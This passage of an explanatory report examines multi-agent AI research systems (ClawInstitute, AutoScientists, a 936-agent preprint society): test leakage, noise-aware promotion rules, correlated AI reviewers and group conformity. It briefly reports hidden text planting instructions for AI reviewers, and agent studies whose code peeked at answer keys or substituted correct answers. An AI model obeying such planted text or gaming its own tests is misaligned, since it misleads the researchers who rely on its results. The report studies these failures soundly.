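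The agents may have learned from round 1, but a group's best result so far can never fall as it tests more mutations, and it tends to rise even if the group chooses at random. Suppose that 190 of the 3,800 mutations, or 5%, have an activity of at least 1.42. Ten random choices would then have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of including at least one of them, and so of doing as well as the agents. If only 19 mutations were that good, the chance would be about 5%, and the agents' result would be much more impressive.

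### What would make the test informative

The agents should therefore at least beat random choice. The researchers could run random choice thousands of times on the same data with very little computing, using the same number of mutations per round, and report how often it did as well as the agents.

A standard optimisation method would be harder to beat. Bayesian optimisation, for example, fits a statistical model to the results so far, then chooses mutations for which the model predicts high activity, along with some for which the prediction is very uncertain, since testing those improves the model most. It costs far less to run than a group of language models. For a fair comparison, the method should also have the scores from any protein models that the agents used. Otherwise the agents might win only because ToolUniverse contains good predictors.

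Neither comparison would test the idea behind ClawInstitute, which is that agents do better research together. For that, the researchers would have to compare the group with a single agent that has the same tools and the same total amount of computing. If five agents each run for an hour, the single agent should run for five hours. It would also help to run five agents separately and pool their proposals. If they did as well as the group on the forum, the benefit would come from having five attempts rather than from the discussion.

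A language model's output varies from run to run, so each arrangement would need several runs. It would be better to use several proteins too, because agents might do well on an enzyme with thousands of known relatives and badly on one with few.

All of this assumes that the agents couldn't look up the answers, which is hard to guarantee with old data. If the laboratory had published its results, they might have been in the language model's training data, or the agents might have found them during the test. By November 2026, ToolUniverse had a tool that could return every score in a MaveDB dataset in a single call. In the invented example, an agent with that tool could download all 3,800 measurements before round 1 and immediately propose the best mutation. It is unclear whether the agents had this tool in March or their protein's data were in MaveDB, but a literature search could have led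 to the same data. Looking up the data wouldn't necessarily be cheating, since a good biologist would also start by checking what others had measured.

The prediction tools could also leak the test results, though less obviously. If a tool's developers trained it on the same measurements, its predictions for this protein would partly reproduce its training data. The agent could then benefit without breaking any rules.

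Leaks of this kind would make the agents seem far better than random choice, which doesn't involve looking anything up. The comparison with a single agent is somewhat safer, because an agent with the same model and tools would have the same advantage as the group. But both might find the best mutation immediately, which would leave no difference to measure.

To check for leaks, the researchers could ask the language model before the test, without tools, to name the protein's best mutations. They could also block the relevant databases and papers, and read the logs afterwards to see what the agents had opened. It would be better still to use unpublished laboratory measurements, provided that the prediction tools hadn't been trained on them either.

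Making new proteins solves the problem more completely, because their measurements can't already be in a database. The Arc Institute first tried its *MULTI-evolve* method on existing protein data, then used it to make new proteins, including an antibody that bound its target 2.7 times as well. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude designed new proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded with 14.

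## How agent teams run experiments through a ClawInstitute server

On 28 May 2026, about ten weeks after the public site opened, Gao and colleagues at the same lab introduced AutoScientists, a system in which teams of AI agents run computer experiments over many hours. It uses ClawInstitute's software more narrowly than the public site does. The agents in each run meet on a private ClawInstitute server and try to find the program that scores best on one task. This is the best-documented use of the software, because Gao and colleagues published the steps each agent follows, the formulas behind its decisions and a detailed record of one run. They have since revised their paper on the system.

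To start a run, a person supplies a task description, data, a way to score programs and, optionally, a program to improve. One test task is to train a small language model in five minutes on a single graphics processor. For this task, the program is a training script with settings such as the model's number of layers, and the score measures how well the model predicts text it wasn't trained on. In the run that Gao and colleagues document most fully, nine agents carried out 75 experiments on this task in about 6.4 hours.

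A team usually has nine agents. Three are analysts, which study the results and propose experiments, and six are experiment agents, which carry them out. All nine use the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. No agent assigns work to the others. An ordinary program repeatedly wakes the agents, and each one reads the shared state to decide what to do next.

### The shared state

The shared state is the common record that every agent can read. Its main parts are these:

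| Part | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Champion | The best program so far, with its settings and instructions for reproducing it |
| Experiment log | Every finished experiment, with its outcome and the change in score |
| Forum | Proposals, criticism, results and explanations of why something worked |
| Roster | The teams, their members and the direction each team is exploring |
| Team queues | Experiments waiting to run and experiments that agents have claimed |
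| Registers of dead ends | Directions that failed, with the effect on the score and the reason for rejecting them |

Each team keeps its own queue, register and notes on its current hypothesis, but the other teams can read them too.

The agents rejected 67 of the 75 experiments in the language-model run, and an agent that starts every session afresh would easily repeat some of them without a written record. In *A Deterministic Testbed for Self-Organizing Agent-Team Coordination*, Friedman (2026) measured this on a much simpler problem, rebuilding the main parts of AutoScientists with a rule-based program in place of the language models and an artificial score whose true maximum was known in advance. The program retired a direction after three failures in a row. With a register of dead ends, it never retested a retired direction and stopped after 36 experiments. Without one, it used its whole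 budget of 60 experiments and spent 36 of them on directions that had already failed. It found the same best answer with or without the register.

Programs coordinated through shared records long before language models existed. Gao and colleagues cite the "blackboard" systems of the 1970s and 1980s, including Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition program that Lee Erman and colleagues described in 1980. Hearsay-II had separate modules for different kinds of clue, such as sounds, words and grammar. The modules communicated through a common store, the blackboard, rather than calling on one another directly. Each module read the current guesses and added or revised guesses when it could, as a group of experts might at a real blackboard.

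Hearsay-II had a scheduler that chose which module would run next, whereas every agent in AutoScientists gets a turn and chooses its own action by following written rules. The agents are also far more flexible than Hearsay-II's modules, because a language model can use almost anything that another agent writes in plain English. But in both systems, a mistake in the shared record can mislead any module or agent that relies on it. Much of AutoScientists' design is meant to keep such mistakes out of the champion.

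### What an agent does when it wakes

At each heartbeat, an AutoScientists agent goes through a fixed series of checks:

1. It reads the roster and the recent forum posts.
2. If there is no roster yet, or a call for discussion is still open, it takes part in the discussion and stops.
3. If the roster doesn't place it on a team, it stops.
4. If it is an experiment agent with a result it hasn't announced, it posts the result and stops.
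5. Otherwise it reads its team's direction, queue and notes along with the current champion, does its normal job, saves its own notes and stops.

The check for unannounced results means that other agents still learn about a finished experiment if a session ends too early. However, discussion takes priority, so the agents may start to reorganise before everyone has posted their latest results. This probably does little harm, because experiment agents log each result before announcing it on the forum.

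### How the agents form teams

A run begins with no teams, so every agent joins the discussion immediately. Each agent reads the task and the champion, if there is one, then posts directions that seem worth exploring. It also ranks its hypotheses by expected impact and gives its reasons. Agents that arrive later criticise the earlier posts and point out gaps. Each agent also votes on whether to continue or end the discussion.

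The discussion ends when a majority of the agents vote to stop. The participating analyst whose name comes last alphabetically then combines the proposals into a roster, which the others adopt at their next heartbeat. The alphabetical rule is deliberately arbitrary, since it picks exactly one agent without another round of discussion.

In the language-model run, the agents wrote 12 substantive posts and formed three teams to work on the model's architecture, the training schedule and throughput (how much training fits into five minutes). The agents cast six votes to stop and six to continue. The six votes to stop would be a majority of the nine agents if each came from a different agent.

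No agent has lasting authority over the others, and in that sense the system has no central planner, as Gao and colleagues say. But the analyst that writes the roster has to decide how to combine proposals that may conflict, and the published steps don't include a vote on the finished roster. Agents can also use the forum to propose changes to the teams, which need the support of the teams affected.

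Before the run starts, people set the number of agents and how many of them are analysts. Gao and colleagues recommend having enough experiment agents to keep the available processors busy, then using a small trial to find the fewest analysts that still give good results. If agents keep making duplicate proposals or rediscovering dead ends, the team is probably too large.

Gao and colleagues also ran AutoScientists on biomedical tasks, for which they gave the agents a starting list of general modelling approaches that a language model had written, to encourage variety. This seems sensible, since nine copies of one model might otherwise have similar first ideas, but it means the agents didn't come up with all their directions on those tasks unaided.

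### How an analyst chooses experiments

An analyst proposes two experiments each time it does its normal job. It first audits the champion's code by listing every number, including those in the middle of a line, and checking the log for numbers that no experiment has varied. An agent that judged for itself which numbers matter could easily overlook some of these. For example, one successful change in the language-model run removed a 2% safety margin from the method that adjusts the model's weights.

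Next, the analyst uses the log to estimate how much each direction matters. A direction here is a setting together with a way of changing it, such as "fewer layers". Its average effect size is the mean of the changes in score, ignoring their signs:

Average effect size = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δₙ|) / n

Each Δ is the difference between an experiment's score and the champion's score, and n is the number of experiments in that direction. If three experiments changed the score by +0.0020, −0.0010 and +0.0006, the average effect size is 0.0012. Directions with fewer than three experiments get a bonus so that agents try them sooner. Directions whose average effect is smaller than the noise in the score go towards the back of the queue.

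The formula ignores signs, so it doesn't separate helpful changes from harmful ones. A direction whose experiments all lowered the score by 0.0100 would rank far above one whose experiments all raised it by 0.0010. This is partly reasonable, since a setting with large effects deserves attention. But "fewer layers" and "more layers" count as separate directions, so a reliably harmful one could stay near the top of the ranking. The agents have to rely on the register of dead ends to avoid pursuing it.

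At least one of the analyst's two proposals must be bold, which means that it does one of the following:

- changes the model's number of weights by at least 10%;
- fixes a confirmed bug in the champion;
- tests a direction that at least two earlier discussions flagged as untested;
- could confirm or refute the team's current hypothesis.

An analyst with no bold idea must explain why in a public comment. This rule counters the tendency in this kind of search to keep making small adjustments to something that already works. In the language-model run, widening the model from 512 to 768 units raised the number of weights from 50 million to 94 million, easily enough to count as bold. A later experiment removed one of the model's eight layers, which cut the number of weights by only about 8%, too little to count as bold, yet it produced the third-largest improvement of the run. Because the size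 of a change is only a rough guide to its value, it helps that the second proposal can be modest.

Other rules keep the proposals varied. The two must explore different directions, and the analysts can't change one setting in the same direction three times in a row. An analyst also can't propose something from a range that has already failed unless it explains what is different this time.

That exception matters because a change can fail with one champion and work with the next. Early in the language-model run, cutting the model from eight layers to six made the score much worse. The model was still narrow, and the cut removed almost half of its weights. After the agents had widened the model, cutting it to seven layers improved the score.

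When a new champion appears, the analyst has to explain why the change worked and propose another way to get the same benefit. The first big improvement in the language-model run came from halving the batch, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment to its weights. This allowed about twice as many adjustments in five minutes. Later improvements made room for more adjustments in other ways. One shortened the stretch of text that some layers look back over, and another removed a layer.

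The method depends on the analyst's explanation being roughly right, and a single experiment often can't show whether it is. When the agents widened the model, they also corrected a learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, because the script ties it to the model's width. The analyst attributed most of the improvement to the corrected rate. That may be right, but the agents changed both at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the rate from that of the width.

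The analyst adds both proposals to the team's queue and posts them on the forum, where other agents can object before anyone spends computing time on them. Gao and colleagues see this criticism as a filter for weak ideas. But the published steps require no waiting period or approval, so an experiment agent that wakes early enough could claim a proposal before anyone has commented on it.

### How an experiment agent claims and runs one

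Each entry in the queue has an identifier, a priority, a description of the code change, the name of the agent that proposed it and a link to the forum post. An experiment agent claims an entry, applies the change to a copy of the champion, then trains and scores the new program. It decides whether the program should become the champion, records the outcome, releases its claim and posts the result.

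If two agents try to claim the same experiment, the server's version check rejects the later claim, and the agent that made it chooses another experiment. Gao and colleagues list such races among the reasons two runs on the same task turn out differently.

Two agents can start different experiments from the same champion and both find an improvement, which the version check doesn't address. If the first program raises the score by 0.0030 and becomes the champion, a second program that gained 0.0020 over the old champion scores lower than the new one. The agent may then reject it, even though the two changes might have worked well together. An analyst that notices this in the log can propose adding the second change to the new champion, which requires another experiment.

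### Telling a real improvement from luck

A program of this kind makes random choices, for example when it sets the model's starting weights. A number called the random seed determines those choices, so the same program gets slightly different scores with different seeds. An agent that accepted every higher score would often treat chance differences as improvements.

AutoScientists therefore compares each improvement with the noise floor, σ, which is the standard deviation of the score when the same program runs with different seeds. The formulas treat higher scores as better, and for tasks where lower is better, such as the language-model task, they reverse the sign. The promotion rule has three outcomes:

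- If the new program beats the champion by more than 2σ, it becomes the champion immediately.
- If it beats the champion by 2σ or less, the agent runs it again with a second seed. It becomes the champion only if both runs beat the old one.
- If it only equals the champion or does worse, the agent rejects it.

The second runs also supply the data for estimating σ, so the agents don't have to spend experiments on measuring it. Each rerun gives a pair of scores for one program. With n pairs, the formula is:

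σ = √[Σ(first score − second score)² / 2n]

The 2 is there because both scores in a pair are noisy, so their squared difference averages twice the variance of a single score.

Suppose the agents have rerun three programs, whose first and second scores differed by 0.0010, 0.0008 and 0.0012. The squared differences add up to 0.00000308. Dividing by 6 and taking the square root gives σ ≈ 0.0007, so 2σ is about 0.0014. A program that beats the champion by 0.0012 therefore needs a second run, while one that beats it by 0.0022 becomes the champion at once.

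Until the agents have three pairs, they use a cautious default instead of an estimated σ. After five pairs, they stop updating the estimate so that new data can't cast doubt on earlier decisions.

Three or even five pairs give only a rough estimate of σ. If the noise follows a normal distribution, an estimate of 0.0007 from three pairs is compatible with a true σ between about 0.0004 and 0.0027. If the true σ were 0.0012, the threshold should be 0.0024, and the program that was ahead by 0.0022 should have had a second run.

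### Why a false promotion spreads

Every team builds on the same champion, so a single false promotion affects them all. Gao and colleagues call this "champion pollution".

Suppose the champion's true score is 0.9000, and an agent tries a change that lowers it to 0.8995. A very lucky run gives 0.9012. If the agent promotes the program without a second run, all the teams inherit a slightly worse program with a recorded score that is 0.0017 too high. Another agent then finds a real improvement of 0.0010. Its program's true score is 0.9005, the best so far, but it appears to be 0.0007 worse than the champion. The agent rejects it, and the improvement may end up in the register of dead ends, where it discourages every team from trying it again.

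A second run would probably have prevented this. It would most likely have scored close to 0.8995, which is below 0.9000, so the change would have failed.

But the second run is a fairly weak test, because the program passes if it beats the champion by any amount. If a change has no effect, the noise is normally distributed, and the champion's score is accurate, the change has about a 2% chance of beating the champion by more than 2σ. It has a further 48% chance of scoring higher by 2σ or less, and half of those cases will pass the second run. The useless change therefore becomes the champion about 26% of the time, compared with 50% if the agent accepted every higher score. The rule is much better at rejecting harmful changes, and one that lowers the true score by σ is accepted only about 3% of the time.

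These odds matter because many of the accepted improvements are small. The noise floor in the language-model run was 0.0010, and five of the seven improvements were smaller than 2σ, so they depended on further runs. One or two of them could well be due to luck, but the run's total improvement was about 17 times the noise floor, which is too large for luck to explain.

Friedman could test the value of confirmation directly because the true scores in the artificial problem were known. With confirmation, the champion's recorded score was 0.0012 higher than its true score. Without confirmation, it was 0.0156 higher, about 13 times as much. The search found the best program in both cases, so luck inflated the score but didn't change which program won. On a harder problem, the inflated score could also send the search in the wrong direction, as in the example above.

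Friedman's rule is stricter than the one in AutoScientists. It averages three runs of every program and requires the average to beat the champion by a clear margin. Friedman's result is therefore good evidence for repeating measurements, but it doesn't show that one extra run is enough. Adding a margin to the second run in AutoScientists would reduce false promotions but also reject more small, real improvements.

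### Near-misses

A program that beats the champion by 2σ or less in its first run and then fails the second is a near-miss. The agents record it and can report it on the forum for other teams to consider.

In the language-model run, the agents improved the score twice by shortening the stretch of earlier text that some layers use, first from half of the full length to a quarter, then to an eighth. When they tried a sixteenth, the two runs gave conflicting results, so the champion stayed the same. This was the only near-miss among the 67 rejected experiments.

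Near-misses are worth reporting because the rule also rejects some real improvements. A change that truly raises the score by σ will fail about 27% of the time because the first or second run was unlucky. Another team that sees the report can try the change again with a later champion or combine it with something else, which would be much less likely if the change were only an entry in a list of failures.

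### Regrouping when progress stalls

Before proposing anything, an analyst checks for signs that the search has stalled: recent experiments, perhaps the last ten, have brought no improvement, or the proposals have become too similar. If it finds either sign, the analyst posts a call for discussion, and the other agents join as they wake. They review all the teams' results and write a new roster, which can merge, split or close teams, create new ones, or move agents between them.

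Regrouping is meant to address the fixed division of work in earlier systems. For example, the schedule team may have tried every setting it can think of while the architecture team has more ideas than it can test. Under a fixed plan, the schedule team would keep testing ever smaller changes. Regrouping lets its agents work on architecture instead.

However, ten failures in a row are weak evidence that a direction is exhausted. In the language-model run, the agents accepted about one experiment in ten. If every experiment had an independent 10% chance of success, ten in a row would all fail about 35% of the time, so a team that is doing well could set off a discussion quite often. This isn't necessarily a serious problem, because the agents can decide to keep the same teams. Discussion uses language-model calls but no graphics-processor time, which Gao and colleagues treat as the scarcer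 resource.

Regrouping unsurprisingly made no difference in Friedman's test, because the artificial score depended on only four settings, and each could be improved separately. There was no new direction to discover halfway through. The settings in a training script are less independent. In the language-model run, for example, the best number of layers depended on the model's width.

The agents continue until time runs out, then leave the champion with a short technical description and a report on what they learned, including the directions that failed. For the language-model run, the report's main conclusion is that many small adjustments to the weights work better than fewer large ones when training time is fixed. According to the report, it would count against this conclusion if doubling the number of adjustments on a similar task, with the same amount of text, brought no improvement.

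## Whether agents catch each other's errors and find new ideas

Fang worries that AI models are too alike and too agreeable to make good colleagues. Fang told John that a group of like-minded people who rarely disagree is unlikely to produce great ideas.

Similar agents tend to miss the same mistakes, so a second reviewer adds little to the first. An agreeable agent may notice a mistake but then give way, or compromise between the right answer and a wrong one. Researchers have measured both effects since 2025, though not on ClawInstitute's public site.

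### Why copies of one model miss the same errors

Two agents that run on the same model have the same weights, and therefore the same knowledge and gaps. Their answers still differ, because a model chooses its words partly at random and each agent has its own notes and instructions. This means a second copy can catch a slip, such as a misread column in a long table. It is much less likely to catch an error caused by a gap in the model's knowledge. If the model never learned that a certain antibody also sticks to the wrong protein, a hundred copies could all approve an experiment that relies on that antibody.

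In a hypothetical case, five reviewers read each post, and each reviewer catches 60% of serious errors. If their misses are independent, the probability that all five miss a given error is 0.4⁵, or about 1%.

Now suppose that the five are copies of one model and that 30% of errors fall in a blind spot where no copy ever catches them. Each copy catches six in seven of the other errors, so its overall rate is still 60%. The chance that all n reviewers miss an error is then:

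P(all miss) = b + (1 − b) × mⁿ

Here b is the share of errors in the blind spot (0.3), and m is the chance that one copy misses a given error outside it (1/7).

| Number of reviewers | Errors caught if misses are independent | Errors caught with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 84.0% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 69.8% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 70.0% |

Copies after the second are almost useless, and they are misleading because five approvals look like strong evidence. Suppose that half of all posts contain one serious error and that reviewers never object to a sound post. About 1% of the posts that all five reviewers approve would be wrong if the reviewers were independent, compared with about 23% if they had the shared blind spot.

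In practice, different models overlap less than this. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. This makes sense, because a reviewer can notice a missing detail only by knowing it should be there. However, Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would also accumulate when reviews are pooled.

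Giving agents different roles seems to help less than using different models. *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science (Torres, 2026), summarizes Yue Shen's account of a protein-design competition. Shen's team had one agent coordinate, one carry out the work and one review it. The separate reviewer helped, but it couldn't guarantee correct work because it shared assumptions with the other agents. Torres also mentions that the researcher Nick Brown found hidden text in published figures telling AI reviewers to give a positive assessment. If a trick like this works on one reviewer, it will probably work on every other reviewer that uses the same model.

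### How accurate AI reviewers are

Individually, the best AI reviewers compare well with human ones. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence.

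| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Weakest human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but a larger share of their criticisms were useful. Only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human was statistically significant. The researchers limited each AI review to five criticisms, which may have kept out some trivial points, while the human reviews averaged almost nine. Most of the AI reviewers' wrong criticisms came from not knowing a subfield's conventions, losing track of long papers with many files, or exaggerating minor issues.

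The same study supports Fang's worry about similarity. When the researchers paired each criticism from one AI reviewer with each criticism from another, about 21% of the pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper. For two human reviewers, it was about 3%. The difference in length exaggerates this contrast. But even two reviews that made the same four criticisms would match in only 4 of 16 pairs, or 25%, so a figure of 21% means the AI reviewers were making largely the same criticisms, even though their models came from three different companies.

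Some agreement is expected, since good reviewers should all notice a paper's main problem. But the three AI reviewers together made only 46% of the specific criticisms that the human reviewers made, although they commented on 83% of the parts of the papers that the humans did. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human reviewer made, and the scientists rated more than 80% of those correct. A panel of humans and AIs therefore covers more than a panel of only one or the other. A human reviewer would probably add more to ClawInstitute's reviews than another agent would.

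King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, go further and conclude that, on every measure they could construct, AI reviews are now better than reviews by well-paid human experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The bioinformatician Heng Li disagrees in *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026). Li points out that King and Worthington used ChatGPT to judge human reviews against reviews by Claude Opus, and that one AI may favour another because the two reason in similar ways. King and Worthington also asked former editors to choose between reviews, but Li doubts that the editors read the papers closely enough to judge the science.

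Li looked for studies in which a paper's authors or reviewers did the judging and found only a handful, with mixed results. In one, authors rated human reviews higher than AI reviews on everything except clarity and politeness. In a much larger study of about 23,000 submissions to the AAAI-26 conference, authors preferred the AI reviews in more categories, but complained most about their weak judgement of the big picture, nitpicking and excessive length. Authors know their own papers best, but they also have a reason to prefer reviews that give them less work. AI reviewers are probably already good at finding specific faults and less good at judging which faults matter.

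Their overall verdicts are much less trustworthy. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) tested four models on 200 articles from 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. All the articles had already passed peer review, yet 605 of the 800 AI reviews recommended major revision or rejection. One model did so for 17.5% of the articles and another for all of them. A model that always recommends major revision doesn't help an editor tell which papers need it. When Hamroun planted one serious flaw in each article, the models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws, so their harsh verdicts didn't reflect careful checking.

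Human reviewers often disagree with each other and miss errors. Kim, Yoon and colleagues cite two experiments at the NeurIPS conference, in 2014 and 2021, in which separate committees reviewed the same submissions. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a 2008 trial by Sara Schroter and colleagues in which reviewers for a medical journal found, on average, fewer than three of the nine major errors planted in a paper. It would be unfair to reject AI review for being inconsistent when human review is too. It is more dangerous to count several similar AI verdicts as separate opinions.

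### A society of 936 agents

The largest test of agents reviewing agents took place on another platform. On 19 November 2026, alphaXiv, a company that runs a site for discussing scientific papers, and many universities released the preprint *A Society of AI Scientists*. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv led the study. Over twelve weeks, 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents, which wrote 936 studies, posted them on a shared preprint server and reviewed one another's work. The study comes closest so far to measuring the kind of system Fang and Gao set out to build.

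*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the study in detail. The study began with one laboratory and grew to five, then 35. The human operators provided hardware, budgets and research topics, but weren't supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. The agents, about two-thirds of which ran on Claude models, exchanged around 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created themselves.

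*936 AI Agents Ran Their Own Scientific Community for Three Months*, a Hebrew article (Blizovsky, 2026), describes the studies as ranging from machine learning to solar physics and checks of medical research. Each came with code, raw data and a record linking its numbers to the experiments that produced them. Most of the experiments trained or tested small language models with at most 14 billion weights, so another agent could check a result by running the code. Agents on a biology forum usually can't do this, because many biological claims have to be tested in a laboratory.

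#### Corrections and audits

In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents corrected themselves in public before publication, 32 times in total, often within hours of announcing a result. The laboratories came to give negative results the same credit as positive ones, and agents then cited both equally often. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported that the evidence supported their main hypothesis.

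This rule may matter more for AI reviewers than for human ones. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found signs that AI reviewers give lower scores to papers that mainly expose failures or limitations, even when human experts rate them as highly as other papers. Without such a rule, a forum of agents might discourage some of its most useful posts.

Agents also audited one another's studies by recalculating the main results from the saved output files, and they reproduced every claim they tested. This is good evidence that the agents didn't invent or miscopy those numbers. But it doesn't show that the experiments were sound, because an auditor can also reproduce a wrong result that a faulty program saved.

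#### Reviewing with and without the code

Something of this kind happened at the Journal of Agent Research, which one laboratory founded in the final week. The journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. Most of its referees read only the text of a paper. When they stopped because the journal had run out of credit, the agent that served as editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes, it found a serious problem in each:

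- a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key;
- a prompt gave the model the functions that it was supposed to discover;
- a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that answers had leaked into its test and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant. Gao had hoped criticism on ClawInstitute would lead to corrections like this, though the editor had found the faults by reading code, and the second agent had to look at its own files.

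The text-only referees did much worse in a direct test. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which openly described the limitation. In the editor's words, the referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". If broken and corrected papers were equally common, an objection would raise the chance that a paper was broken from 50% to only 52%.

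Sixteen pairs is a small sample, and the editor had three successes but no matching test on sound papers. Better evidence on the referees' criticisms comes from a larger test, in which a guest editor turned 276 of them into programs and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor.

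Text-only criticism is thus useful as a list of things to test. About half of the major objections were decisive, but nobody could have identified them from the reviews alone. The referees also judged severity unreliably, since a fifth of the points they called "minor" were fatal. On ClawInstitute, where agents have tools to run code, a reviewer who attaches a test would be far more valuable than several who only comment.

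The agents were weakest at interpretation. Among 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% wrongly presented this as proof that no effect existed, since a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. A reviewer would have had to understand what the numbers meant to catch either kind of error, because running the code again wouldn't have exposed it.

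### Whether the 936 agents had new ideas

In the first of two tests of originality, the researchers compared 202 of the agents' studies with matched human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models read the texts without the authors' names and scored them out of ten. The agents' studies scored higher for matching claims to the evidence (by 2.08 points), rigour (by 2.01) and detail for reproducing the work (by 1.27). The human preprints scored higher for novelty (by 0.39 points) and significance (by 0.30).

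The agents' papers had an overall advantage over human papers, but it came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories didn't differ significantly overall from the human ones, so the advantage probably came more from the process than from the agents. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) therefore generalized too broadly when it reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research.

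The small gap in novelty is also hard to trust. The Gemini judges read only text, and the study found that all 21 text-only judging set-ups it checked failed a simple test involving scrambled text. AI judges may also favour AI ideas. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), two models rated 5,000 sets of human and AI hypotheses and scored the AI ones 18% and 53% higher for novelty. The researchers treat this as a tendency of the judges, not as proof that the AI hypotheses were newer. If the Gemini judges had a similar tendency with full papers, the real gap in novelty would be larger than 0.39 points.

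Some evidence suggests that models judge originality poorly in general. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to assess finance papers and checked which ones leading journals published. The model's ratings of correctness and writing helped predict publication, but its ratings of originality and significance added nothing. Newer models may do better, but relying on AI votes to pick out a forum's most original posts would be a considerable risk.

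In the second comparison, the researchers compared the content of 125 agent studies on continual learning with that of 166 human papers from leading conferences. Continual learning, the agents' most popular subject, concerns how a model can learn new things without losing old ones. Of the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or type of problem, compared with 20% of the agent studies. A fix that beat the strongest existing method appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent studies. Most agent studies diagnosed a problem in a test that the agents had built themselves but proposed no solution.

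These differences are too large to dismiss, but the comparison is unfair to the agents. Conferences reject most submissions and tend to favour papers with a new method, while the 125 agent studies went through no comparable selection. A fairer test would use all human papers on the subject, including rejected ones. The gap would probably shrink, but it is unlikely to disappear.

The agents didn't build on one another's work much either. Their citation chains, in which one study cites another that cites a third, were no longer than expected by chance. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores followed an early leader instead of exploring. AutoScientists could have the same problem, because its agents all see the same champion and start from it. Its rules requiring bold proposals and varied directions are meant to counter this.

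### Groups against their best member

Agreeableness is easier to see when agents have to reach a common answer than in reviews, where AI models often seem too harsh. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four agents discuss a problem for four rounds, then took a majority vote.

One of the problems was a classic exercise in which a crew stranded on the Moon must rank 15 items by usefulness. The researchers gave one agent the reasoning behind NASA's own ranking, which made it the expert. The team's error was about 79% greater than the expert's when the other agents didn't know who the expert was, and 82% greater when they did. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

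The transcripts show why the teams did badly. In one, the expert argued against moving a heating unit up the ranking because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon in temperature-controlled suits. Another agent called the points valid but proposed moving the unit up anyway, as a compromise. Teams that compromised more made larger errors, and larger teams did worse. But compromising also protected teams from sabotage, so a single agent that argued for the worst possible ranking had little effect.

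The agents in the Moon exercise ran only on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, small models from 2024. The researchers also tested newer and stronger models on five sets of exam-like questions. They report that these teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of a hypothetical member who is right whenever anyone on the team is right. Compared with the best real model, teams that weren't told who was strongest did slightly worse on four sets and 10.5 percentage points worse on the fifth. Teams that were told who was strongest on each question beat the best model on four of the five sets.

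So discussion didn't always waste the expert's knowledge. At least with stronger models, the difficulty was knowing whom to trust, and a research forum can't show its agents whom to trust on each question. On ClawInstitute, an agent that is right about a protein may have to persuade other agents without having more authority than they do. It would help if the agent could run a test to settle the question.

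Teams also cost more, so it matters whether they beat one agent with the same resources. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using the same tools, prompts and computing budget. On financial analysis, which agents can divide into parts, the best team result was 80.8% better than a single agent's. The worst was 70.0% lower, on a planning task in which each step depended on the ones before.

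Four other findings bear on ClawInstitute. Teams did relatively badly on tasks that needed many tools, because communicating used up part of a limited budget. They also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. Agents that worked separately and didn't check each other magnified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a central coordinator checked the work. Agents that talked directly to one another, as on a forum, gained 9.2% on searching the web.

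The researchers' formula explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, so the 45% threshold is a rough guide at best. Still, the study suggests that a forum is better for searching in many directions than for work that has to be done in order. It also gives a reason to retest old results on teams of agents, because a group that helped a weak model may only slow down a strong one.

*CORAL* (2026) describes agents that write and improve programs for mathematical and computing problems and share a lasting memory of what they have tried. Four agents found solutions that no single agent found, even when the single agent had four times as much computing. This is close to the comparison that the ClawInstitute protein test lacked. But the result doesn't show that discussion helped, because four separate agents without the shared memory might also have found some of those solutions.

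### Groups that found new mathematics

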